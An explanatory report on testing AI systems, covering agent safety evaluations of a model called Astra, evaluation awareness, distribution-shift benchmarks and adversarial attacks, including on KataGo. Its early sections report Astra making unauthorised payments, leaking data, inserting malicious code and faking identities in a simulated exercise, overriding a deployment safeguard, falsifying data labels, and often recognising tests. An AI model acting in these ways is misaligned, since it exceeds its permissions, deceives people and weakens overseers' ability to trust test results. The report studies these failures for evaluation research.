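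The policy removed more than half of the older model's failures but made little difference to Astra's. Astra's remaining failures are mostly unauthorised transactions (4.3 per cent with the policy) and data leaks (4.5 per cent). The tasks were deliberately tricky, but these rates would still concern a company planning to let an agent handle thousands of orders, particularly since a payment or a leak is harder to undo than a misfiled document.

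### Conditions the developer did not choose

OpenAI states that its alignment tests include situations outside Astra's training distribution and that it constructed several of them after training had finished. These situations belong to the third level described earlier, where a condition is new to the model but known to the developer. The security puzzles in the table show how an unexpected incident can become a known test condition. OpenAI wrote that test after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026 while attempting similar puzzles. It placed a second copy of the answer in a part of the test system that the model had no permission to attack, then chose problems so hard that the model would nearly always fail if it stayed within its permissions.

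Astra never attacked the forbidden copy, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3 per cent of runs. OpenAI cautions that it tested for such attacks with only two planted services in one type of task.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced models, got a much more worrying result in a related test. It simulated hard security exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by mistake and earlier attempts had failed. In some runs, Astra tried to slip malicious code into unrelated open-source software and created fake identities to win the trust of the software's maintainers. Other language models simulated the internet, so nothing real was at risk.

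When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When one added restriction ruled it out more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500, so a developer who had tested only that version would have found almost no failures. The model often asked for permission first, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

The two tests had different targets, settings and designers, so they aren't directly comparable. But the zero result on OpenAI's puzzles didn't hold in a similar situation. AISI adds that it tested only a narrow range of unwanted behaviour.

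OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks to get closer to ordinary conditions. It kept each conversation up to the final turn and had Astra and Sol each write a new final turn, while a language model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, defined as something a reasonable user wouldn't anticipate and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags (0.063 per cent) and Sol 73 (0.135 per cent). In one of Astra's cases, a user had asked for an emergency change, and the model altered a safeguard that blocked unreviewed code from going live.

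These tasks came from real work, so nobody designed them to be difficult or easy. They also came from employees of an AI company, and OpenAI warns of a distribution shift between internal and external use. An accountant or a school might present the model with situations that never occur in that sample.

### Verdicts and revisions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. The comparison is reasonable if Opus 5 resembles Fable 5 in the ways that matter, but any weakness in the earlier assessment carries over.

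*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique posted on the forum LessWrong, makes a more specific complaint about an earlier Anthropic card. It argues that some of the card's reassuring conclusions depend on comparisons or tests that the card's own findings put in doubt. Its examples include a verdict of "very low" alignment risk that depends partly on similar models judging one another, and a drop in resistance to attacks during computer use that gets too little attention. The critique disputes how much the evidence can support, without calling Opus 4.8 unsafe. Outsiders could raise this dispute only because Anthropic had published the evidence.

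Developers also revise cards after release. By the end of September, OpenAI had corrected Astra's health scores for a faulty test setup, added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability elsewhere, and added information on dots, an always-on agent that runs on the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives a date for nearly every document it lists, including an update to the Gemini 4 Argon card on 13 October 2026. A quoted figure may therefore differ from the one in the current version, so it helps to note which version was used when comparing models.

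### When the model recognises a test

All of these results depend on a model acting in a test as it would in use. A model may act differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. Researchers usually look for this recognition in the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, 9.6 per cent of Astra's runs contained a remark that the model was being tested, compared with 2.8 per cent of Sol's and 0.76 per cent of the original work.

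The rates were much higher in tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that examines models for deception. Astra's reasoning referred to being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and in 50.6 per cent at the maximum. In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because it had only three days with the model, which often noted that it was in a test.

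A little arithmetic shows why. Let a be the share of test runs that the model treats as a test, r₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and r₀ its rate when it takes the situation for real. The rate that the evaluators measure is

m = a · r₁ + (1 − a) · r₀.

Suppose the model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the runs it believes are real and never in those it believes are tests. If it treats half the runs as tests, the evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 5 per cent. If it treats 95 per cent of them as tests, they will measure 0.5 per cent, a twentieth of the rate they want to know. The chain of thought gives them only a rough idea of how many runs the model treats as tests, because the model can act on a cue without writing it down.

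One partial check is to discard the runs in which a model says it is being tested. When OpenAI did this in the replay, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, slightly better than the 53 per cent for the full set, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement. OpenAI also measured how realistic the replay was by asking a language model to pick the genuine run out of each pair. It picked Astra's replayed run as the genuine one 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

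Testing can also make a model seem more careless than it would be with real systems, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation has reason to believe that nobody will be hurt. In AISI's security exercises, Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated and sometimes spotted genuine errors in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly concluded that they were fake, the 12 per cent would be much weaker evidence about real use. AISI doesn't yet know whether this was the case. It notes that in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted out of bounds.

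OpenAI likens a model reasoning about how it will be graded to a test leaking into the training data. In both cases, the score may reflect something specific to the test. The problem is worse for rare and adverse conditions because evaluators usually have to stage them. A scenario with a broken payment system, a careless colleague and a forgotten password all in one afternoon may look more like a test than a normal day at work.

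### What official bodies test and require

Government institutes can test models before release and choose conditions that the developer did not, as AISI did with Astra. In 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes also held a joint exercise on agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, with some of the tests in several languages. Testing in other languages is useful because an agent's safeguards may work less well outside English. The institutes were mainly trying out testing methods, so the exercise provides more evidence about how to evaluate agents than about which products are reliable.

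The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prepared by an international group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap" in which results from tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The report cites evaluation awareness as one reason such testing has become harder.

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this resilience. It also requires protection against attacks such as manipulated inputs, and providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

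Article 15 covers several adverse conditions that system cards describe in little detail, but it prescribes no particular test and sets no maximum failure rate. The instructions go to the organisation that deploys the system, so the public may never see them. Being capable doesn't by itself make a general-purpose assistant high-risk, so Article 15 may not apply to many of the agents in the Index unless someone uses them for one of the listed purposes.

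The duties haven't taken effect yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Until then, European buyers of such systems will mostly depend on what the developer volunteers or what they can negotiate in a contract.

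## Image and text models on shifted data

Researchers who work with public data can change one condition and run a test again, which outsiders can seldom do with the finished products described in system cards. Their usual design, one of the oldest in the field, is to train a model on one dataset and score it on another that differs in a known way. Most of this work uses images, partly because, as Yu and colleagues note, pictures vary in ways that people can easily name, such as style or background. Many of the best-known results come from outdated networks, but researchers still use the designs and disagree about what they measure.

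### Artificial corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, a test based on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. A program takes the photographs that researchers normally use for testing and damages them in 15 ways, using noise, blur, weather and digital effects. For example, it adds fog to a picture, blurs it as though the camera had moved, or compresses the file too heavily. Each type of damage has five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged versions of every photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training networks on these effects, so that the effects would still be new to the networks during testing.

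Every damaged picture has a clean original with the same correct label, so any extra mistakes come from the damage. To score a network f on one type of corruption c, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates E at the five severities s and divide by the total for AlexNet, an image network from 2012:

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c).

Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps a severe effect such as fog from counting for more than a mild one such as brightness. The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 ratios. AlexNet scores 100 per cent by definition, and lower scores are better.

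ResNet-50, a later and deeper network than AlexNet, made about 77 per cent as many mistakes as AlexNet on damaged photographs (a score of 76.7 per cent). On clean photographs it made 55 per cent as many, with an error rate of 23.9 per cent compared with AlexNet's 43.5 per cent.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also compared how much the damage raised each network's error rate. For example, an old network might get 40 per cent of clean pictures and 80 per cent of damaged ones wrong, while a new network gets 20 and 62 per cent wrong. The new network makes fewer mistakes on damaged pictures, but the damage raises its error rate by 42 percentage points, compared with 40 for the old network. By this measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets.

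Researchers say a network degrades gracefully when its errors rise only a little on corrupted images. This is narrower than failing gracefully, which could include reporting that a picture is too blurred to identify. ImageNet-C gives no credit for such a report because it requires one of 1,000 labels for every picture.

ImageNet-C may make networks look more fragile than they would be in use. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes an argument that such tests treat every corruption as completely new, even when the model has already encountered it many times. A camera with a frosted lens takes thousands of frosted pictures in a row, and a system could adjust to them. But a good score may also overstate the robustness of a network trained on similar effects. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite work in which training on one kind of blur didn't carry over to other kinds,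 so a network trained on the 15 listed effects might still fail on others.

### A second test set from the same source

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt ImageNet's test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to the same website at around the same time as the originals, and hired workers on the same crowdsourcing service to check the labels. If the copy had been exact, networks should have scored the same on the 10,000 new pictures as on the original test set, give or take about one percentage point for chance.

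Recht and colleagues recreated the ImageNet test set with new images, following the original collection process closely. Image classifiers' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best network dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and accuracy there fell by 3 to 15 points.

One possible cause was overuse of the old test. Researchers had tuned networks against the same pictures for almost ten years and might have fitted the pictures instead of the task. If so, recent networks, with the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. They tended to lose slightly less, and the ranking of the networks barely changed. On ImageNet, the results lay close to a straight line:

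new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

Each point a model gained on the old test came with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, accuracies were almost exactly the same as on the old test.

Small choices about which photographs to keep therefore moved scores by more than ten points. When an answer counted as correct if the right label was among a network's top five, the loss was equal to about five years of progress. The line also implies that the gap would shrink only slowly as scores on the old test rose. A perfect score on the old test would correspond to about 91 per cent on the new one, although no network scored high enough to check this.

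### Hospitals, cameras and reviewers

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists in each application to assemble *WILDS*, ten datasets with shifts like those that occur when a hospital buys a model trained elsewhere. Artificial fog and copied test sets don't capture such shifts. The table gives seven of their results for models trained in the standard way.

| Task | What differs in the shifted test | Measure | Comparison score | Shifted score |
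|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Identify animals in wildlife photographs | New cameras | F1 score | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Find heads of wheat in field photographs | New places and times | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Classify land use in satellite images | Later years, worst region | Accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Detect toxic online comments | Worst demographic group | Accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
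| Predict star ratings from reviews | New reviewers, tenth percentile | Accuracy | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Complete computer code | New projects | Accuracy | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The F1 score combines the share of a species' animals that the model finds with the share of its identifications that are correct. For reviews, the tenth percentile is the accuracy that the model reaches or exceeds for nine in ten reviewers.

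The gaps aren't all comparable. For toxic comments, the first score is an average over all comments and the second covers only the group on which the model does worst. A gap can also arise because the new cases are harder for any model. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to tell apart.

To allow for this, Koh and colleagues trained a comparison model on a mixture that included data from the new conditions, where they had enough of it, and tested both models on those conditions. The wheat and satellite rows use this comparison, so most of their losses come from missing training data rather than harder pictures. The hospital row doesn't use it, so part of its 23-point fall could reflect more difficult slides.

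For WILDS, Koh and colleagues selected datasets on which standard models lost a lot of accuracy. They left out others that showed no appreciable drop, including object recognition for driving in different locations and product reviews from different categories and years. WILDS therefore shows that a change of hospital or camera can greatly reduce accuracy, but not how often this happens.

Three training methods designed to cope with shifts brought no improvement on most of the datasets and sometimes made results worse. The exception was the toxic comments dataset, where the best method raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 56 to 70 per cent.

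Researchers have found similar losses when text comes from a new source. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) reports that models trained to answer questions about Wikipedia articles did poorly on newspaper articles, Reddit posts and product reviews. Even training on a dataset with ten genres didn't prepare large pretrained models for sentences taken from image captions.

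A problem similar to the one with wheat also occurs with text. To stop models from relying on a shortcut, researchers write new questions that models can't answer by using it. According to the survey, the new questions often differ in other ways too, such as requiring arithmetic. A lower score may then come from the loss of the shortcut or from the arithmetic.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

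Suppose network A gets 80 per cent of ordinary pictures right and 75 per cent of shifted ones, while network B gets 90 and 76 per cent. B has the better score on shifted pictures, but it loses 14 points where A loses only five. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use this example to argue that a shifted score mixes robustness with general ability. They separate the two with a quantity called *effective robustness*, which is the accuracy on shifted data beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts:

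ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is ordinary accuracy, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted data, and β is the trend among networks trained without special attention to robustness. Taori and colleagues fit that trend on a transformed scale, but the line Recht and colleagues found can be used instead. It predicts 68.6 per cent for A (1.11 × 80 − 20.2) and 79.7 per cent for B. A's effective robustness is therefore +6.4 points and B's is −3.7 points.

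Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet networks in 213 test conditions. Among networks trained in the standard way, ordinary accuracy strongly predicted accuracy on newly collected photographs, accounting for nearly all of the variation on ImageNetV2, the test set from Recht and colleagues, and 95 per cent on ObjectNet. This supports the optimistic view that developers who build better models will get better results under shift without any special effort.

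By contrast, many techniques designed to improve robustness gave networks effective robustness against artificial corruptions, but this barely carried over to new photographs. The correlation between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one. A good result on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence that a model will work with a new camera or in a new city.

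Effective robustness can also rise while a network's accuracy on shifted data falls. Networks trained on images altered to fool them had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on a test of similar video frames. Yet ResNet-50 networks trained this way got 8.5 points fewer of the shifted frames right, on average, than the same network without that training. Their ordinary accuracy had fallen so far that the trend predicted even lower accuracy on the shifted frames. Taori and colleagues therefore want a technique to improve both effective robustness and accuracy on the shifted data.

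Only training on much larger and more varied image collections helped across several natural shifts, and it did not always help. Several networks trained on a billion Instagram photographs gained about 1.5 points of effective robustness on new photographs, while one trained on 300 million pictures from another collection gained nothing. On ImageNetV2, extra data at best reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

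Whether the optimistic view holds also depends on the dataset. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel and colleagues (2022) adapted more than 31,000 networks to new tasks and tested them on 172 pairs of datasets. Ordinary and shifted accuracy tended to rise together, but the relationship differed greatly between datasets, so a hospital can't assume that the close fit on ImageNet holds for its scans.

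The way researchers select test cases can also distort the trend. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one ResNet-50 had misclassified. Among models more accurate than that network on ImageNet, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. As in OpenAI's safety tests, later models score higher partly because the cases were chosen because an earlier model got them wrong.

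### Equal scores, different models

A trend across many networks is little help in comparing two networks with the same accuracy on ordinary held-out data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models with equal scores on such data could perform differently in stress tests, which deliberately change the conditions. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ in other ways.

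Suppose that in every training hospital, tumour slides have unusual cell shapes and a slightly darker stain. One training run might produce a model that relies on shape, and another a model that relies on stain. Both would pass a test on held-out slides from the same hospitals, because shape and stain always go together there. At a hospital that stains all its slides darkly, only the model that relies on shape would still work.

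The toxic-comment results in WILDS fit this pattern. When Koh and colleagues repeated the training, the standard deviation between runs was 0.1 points for average accuracy and 3.6 points for accuracy on the worst-performing demographic group. Some of the larger spread may come from the smaller number of comments in that group, but the average score doesn't show this variation.

If a company stress-tests a model and then retrains it on slightly newer data, the stress test results may change even if the ordinary test score doesn't. The company won't know unless it runs the stress tests again.

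### Shifts that occur together

According to Yu and colleagues, most image datasets for this kind of testing contain only one type of shift. When a model is in use, several conditions often change at once. For example, a self-driving car sent to another country may encounter unfamiliar weather, streets and driving habits.

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, built combined shifts from datasets that record several features of each picture. One dataset has coloured shapes, and the model must name the shape. Jeon and colleagues changed which pictures went into training in three ways:

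- For a *spurious correlation*, they made nearly all squares red and nearly all hearts blue, so colour gives the answer away.
- For *low data drift*, they made red shapes rare in training, though they are common in the test.
- For an *unseen data shift*, they left blue shapes out of training altogether.

The test set contained every combination equally often. Applying different changes to different features, such as object colour and background colour, produced combined shifts. Across 168 pairs of training and test data, 26 algorithms and more than 100,000 models, combined shifts usually lowered accuracy more than single ones. The exception was spurious correlation, which lowered accuracy so much on its own that adding another shift made almost no difference. Evaluators therefore can't estimate a combined loss by adding up the losses from separate tests.

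Jeon and colleagues also found that a method that helps with one shift tends to help with others. Taori and colleagues had found little transfer from corrupted images to new photographs, but the two studies compare different things. Most of the shifts in Jeon and colleagues' newer study come from rearranging pictures within one dataset, so the methods may face more closely related problems.

The studies also score methods differently. Jeon and colleagues compare plain accuracy, without subtracting the accuracy expected from a model's results on ordinary data. One of their most successful techniques was *augmentation*, training on randomly altered copies of the pictures, which improved results even when there was no shift. A user would welcome that improvement, but Taori and colleagues would not count all of it as robustness.

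Prior training helped more than any of the algorithms designed to handle shifts. On the datasets with constructed shifts, a basic network called ResNet-18 averaged 62.4 per cent when trained from scratch and 81.5 per cent when it had already learned from ImageNet. Prior training also complicates the test, because a network that has learned from ImageNet has probably seen blue objects before, even if the researcher removed them from the training data for the task.

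### Methods built around a known test

A shift can also lose its novelty because researchers know how the test works. VQA-CP tests models that answer questions about pictures. In an older dataset, most questions of the form "Is there a …?" had the answer "yes", so a model could often do well without using the picture. VQA-CP rearranges the same questions, separately for each of 65 question openings, so that answers common in training are rare in the test and vice versa.

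Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that most methods published for VQA-CP exploited this reversal. To show how much this could raise a score, they wrote a program that ignores the picture and everything in the question except its opening words. It counts how often each answer followed that opening in training, then guesses at random with the frequencies inverted.

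The program got 83 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, while the best published method in the comparison got 73 per cent. On questions with numerical answers, it scored 49 per cent against 31 per cent. On all other questions, where random guesses rarely work, it scored almost zero.

A second trick was to stop a standard model from giving the answer it ranked highest. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions in the test rose from 43 to 82 per cent, but accuracy on questions distributed as in training fell from 79 to 44 per cent. The model was no better at using the picture.

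Two common habits made such tricks hard to notice. VQA-CP had no separate data for choosing a model's settings, so many researchers chose them using the test questions. Many also checked ordinary performance by retraining the model on the older dataset, where answers were more evenly balanced. The retrained model did well, which hid how badly the original did on familiar questions.

Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both familiar and shifted questions. They also want future tests to include several types and degrees of shift, so that no single trick works on all of them. WILDS avoids part of the problem by supplying extra data for choosing settings. For wildlife photographs, these data come from cameras that appear in neither the training set nor the test set. But the people who designed the methods tested on VQA-CP knew about its reversed answers all along,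 so the answers were new only to the models.

### Between and beyond the training examples

A test on unfamiliar cases may require little more than interpolating between familiar ones. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) separates several situations that the label "out-of-distribution" covers. The researchers used pictures described by a few features, such as size, shape and colour, and trained models to estimate those features.

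In *interpolation*, a model trains on small and large hearts and is tested on medium ones, which lie between the known cases. In *extrapolation*, it trains on small and medium hearts and is tested on large ones, which lie beyond them. In *composition*, every size and shape appears in training but not every pairing, so a model trained on small hearts and large squares is tested on large hearts and small squares. All three tests use pictures absent from training, so a reader who learns only that a model passed an out-of-distribution test can't tell which kind it passed.

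Composition is a practical problem because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features with five values each give 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combinations. No training set for a realistic task will include them all, so nearly every system has to handle some combinations absent from its training data.

Schott and colleagues tested 17 approaches with more than 2,000 models, and all of them struggled. Results became much worse as the pictures became more realistic. When one feature fell outside the training range, the models usually predicted a value inside it, such as a medium size for a large heart. This error is hard to notice because a medium size is a plausible answer.

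The errors were mostly limited to the unfamiliar property. When only size was unfamiliar, the models still estimated colour and position reasonably well. A system built from such estimates might therefore lose one and still use the rest, provided that something else detects which one is wrong.

### Models trained on the web

All of these designs are weaker when researchers don't know what a model was trained on, because they can then only assume that the test data is shifted. Hendrycks and Dietterich allowed researchers to train on any data in addition to ImageNet, but asked them to state clearly whether it included the test corruptions. That was a reasonable request when a laboratory could list its datasets. But training data gathered from across the web almost certainly includes blurred, foggy and badly compressed photographs, and it may include ImageNet-C itself, which has been available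 to download for years.

ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet are particularly likely to test conditions that a model's training data already covered, because they have no training data of their own and researchers use them to test models that others have trained. The gains that Taori and colleagues found from larger training datasets may therefore come partly from this overlap. The overlap doesn't matter to someone who needs the model for foggy photographs, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to predict how the model will handle a condition nobody anticipated.

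The comparison by Jeon and colleagues shows that a constructed shift can be meaningless for a model that never trained on the restricted data. They tested several general models that work with both pictures and text, including OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, without further training. GPT-4o identified about 93 per cent of the coloured shapes. But it had never trained on the restricted set of shapes, so removing blue from that set changed nothing for it. Its score therefore measures its ability to recognise shapes rather than to cope with a missing colour.

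The same model did far worse on the realistic datasets than on shapes. It correctly identified about 52 per cent of the animals in wildlife photographs and correctly classified about 25 per cent of the satellite images. On tumour slides it scored 58 per cent, where guessing would score about 50. The general models averaged 82 per cent on the datasets with constructed shifts and 32 per cent on the realistic ones. Smaller networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on each realistic task averaged above 60 per cent.

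Newer models may well do better on these images. But an evaluator who doesn't know how many tumour slides GPT-4o trained on can't tell whether its 58 per cent reflects a large shift or a hard task.

The wording of the prompt also affected the results. LLaVA-1.5, another of the general models, named 49 per cent of the coloured shapes correctly with one prompt and 86 per cent with another, using the same pictures. If an evaluator worded the prompts differently for two datasets, a gap of 37 points between them could come from the prompts alone.

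## Tests in which an opponent chooses the input

An opponent searches for inputs on which a model fails, whereas the shifted datasets contain whatever a new hospital or camera happens to produce. Researchers run such searches partly because some systems will face people who want them to fail, such as fraudsters, and partly because a search can find weaknesses that a random sample of cases would almost never reveal.

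### Worst-case error

The tester first decides which changes to permit. For images, the usual rule is that no colour value may change by more than a small amount ε. If x is a picture, y its correct label and δ the change, the worst-case error of a model f on n test pictures is

E(f, ε) = (1/n) · Σᵢ max { 1[f(xᵢ + δ) ≠ yᵢ] : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }.

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any one colour value, and 1[…] equals 1 if the model gets the altered picture wrong and 0 otherwise. A picture counts as an error if any permitted change makes the model fail, however unlikely that change would be by chance.

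A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, each between 0 and 255. Suppose a simple model multiplies each value by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. For one picture of a cat, the total is 100. If random noise moves every value up or down by 8, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically shifts by about 4 (8 × 0.01 × √3,072). An opponent who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that they all lower the total. It then falls by about 246 (8 × 0.01 × 3,072), and the model no longer answers "cat". Both altered pictures would look much like the original to a person, but a tester who tried only random noise would almost certainly miss the failure.

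Finding the worst change for a real network is much harder, so testers use attack programs that search for an effective one. Because a weak attack can miss a change that works, the true error may be higher than the measured error, except where someone can prove mathematically that no permitted change would work.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

Many attack programs follow the *gradient*, which indicates how a slight change to each colour value would affect the model's error. A defence can make the gradient useless, for instance by adding random noise inside the network, without eliminating the pictures that fool the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless. Those seven looked strong against standard attacks, but attacks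 designed to get round this problem could defeat them.

Evaluators now expect defences to be tested with an *adaptive attack*, which someone designs after studying the defence. Adaptive attacks are easy to do badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that designing these attacks cannot be automated.

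Researchers have looked for shortcuts, including a list of five warning signs that a defence only hides its weaknesses. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the list misses some cases, so a defence without the warning signs may still be weak. Some tests of prompt injection and jailbreaks can also miss weaknesses, because they use an attacker that doesn't adapt to the defence. One example is the detector benchmark in *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026).

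RobustBench hosts the best-known public rankings of image models, which use a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. This makes the scores comparable, but it also lets designers tailor their models to those attacks, so RobustBench also accepts adaptive evaluations from outsiders. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust networks lose, reports that RobustBench's main ranking for CIFAR-10 has 98 models, the newest from 2024.

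Current scores under attack are far above zero but well below accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten CIFAR-10 entries from a March 2026 copy of the ranking, though they aren't necessarily its leaders. One gets 88.7 per cent of ordinary pictures right, and 66.1 per cent when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8. Another scores 93.7 per cent on ordinary pictures and 63.9 per cent under attack.

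On ImageNet, testers usually allow changes of up to 4. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports one network with 79.1 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs and 53.1 per cent under AutoAttack. Another network in the comparison had 48.4 per cent accuracy under a single gradient attack and 42.4 per cent under AutoAttack on the same 1,000 photographs, so using only the single attack would have overstated its robustness by six points.

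### Beating a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture each other's stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it examines possible continuations, and it plays better when it examines more positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions a move.

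Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, only to beat KataGo. The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could query KataGo's network to predict its moves in any position. It started by playing randomly against an early version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as it learned to win. KataGo didn't learn during these games.

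The first attacker exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo, playing without looking ahead, to pass while the attacker was ahead under the rules for computer Go. The attacker then passed as well, which ended the game. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing if a pass could change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. KataGo could be led to build a large ring of stones, which the attacker then captured whole. The new attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo didn't look ahead. It also won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unpatched version when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move. Examining more positions helped KataGo only a little. At ten million positions a move, which takes over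 an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

The attacker loses to human amateurs at Go, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges one kind of position. Ordinary play hadn't exposed this weakness. KataGo had trained against copies of itself, which shared the weakness and were unlikely to exploit it. Enthusiasts and professionals had also used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Even an enormous test set drawn from all those games could have contained almost no examples of the problem.

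A Go expert on the team learned the trick from records of the attacker's games. Playing without help from a computer, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online more than 90 per cent of the time. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

KataGo's confidence estimates also gave no useful warning of these failures. For most of a typical lost game, it put its chance of winning above 99 per cent, and the estimate often didn't fall until one move before it lost the ring.

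### What happened when defenders retrained

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which an opponent was using the ring attack. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the retrained program when it searched 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against this version, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games even though KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move.

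Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was retraining by KataGo's developers, which continued into 2024. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of training an attacker and then training KataGo to beat it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a transformer, the kind of network used in most language models.

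| Program attacked | Attacker | Positions per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New attacker, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
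| Transformer program | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The other attacks in the table are variations on the ring. Human players find these variations about equally easy to handle, but a program trained against one version often lost to the next. The transformer results also make it unlikely that the convolutional network caused these losses.

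The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the team's plain-language account, reports that the ring attacker won 27 per cent of games against the December 2023 program at 65,536 positions a move, down from the 65 per cent in the table. The separately trained attacker won only 4 per cent of games when the program examined 4,096 positions. But training that attacker took less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the program it attacked, so a determined opponent could keep trying.

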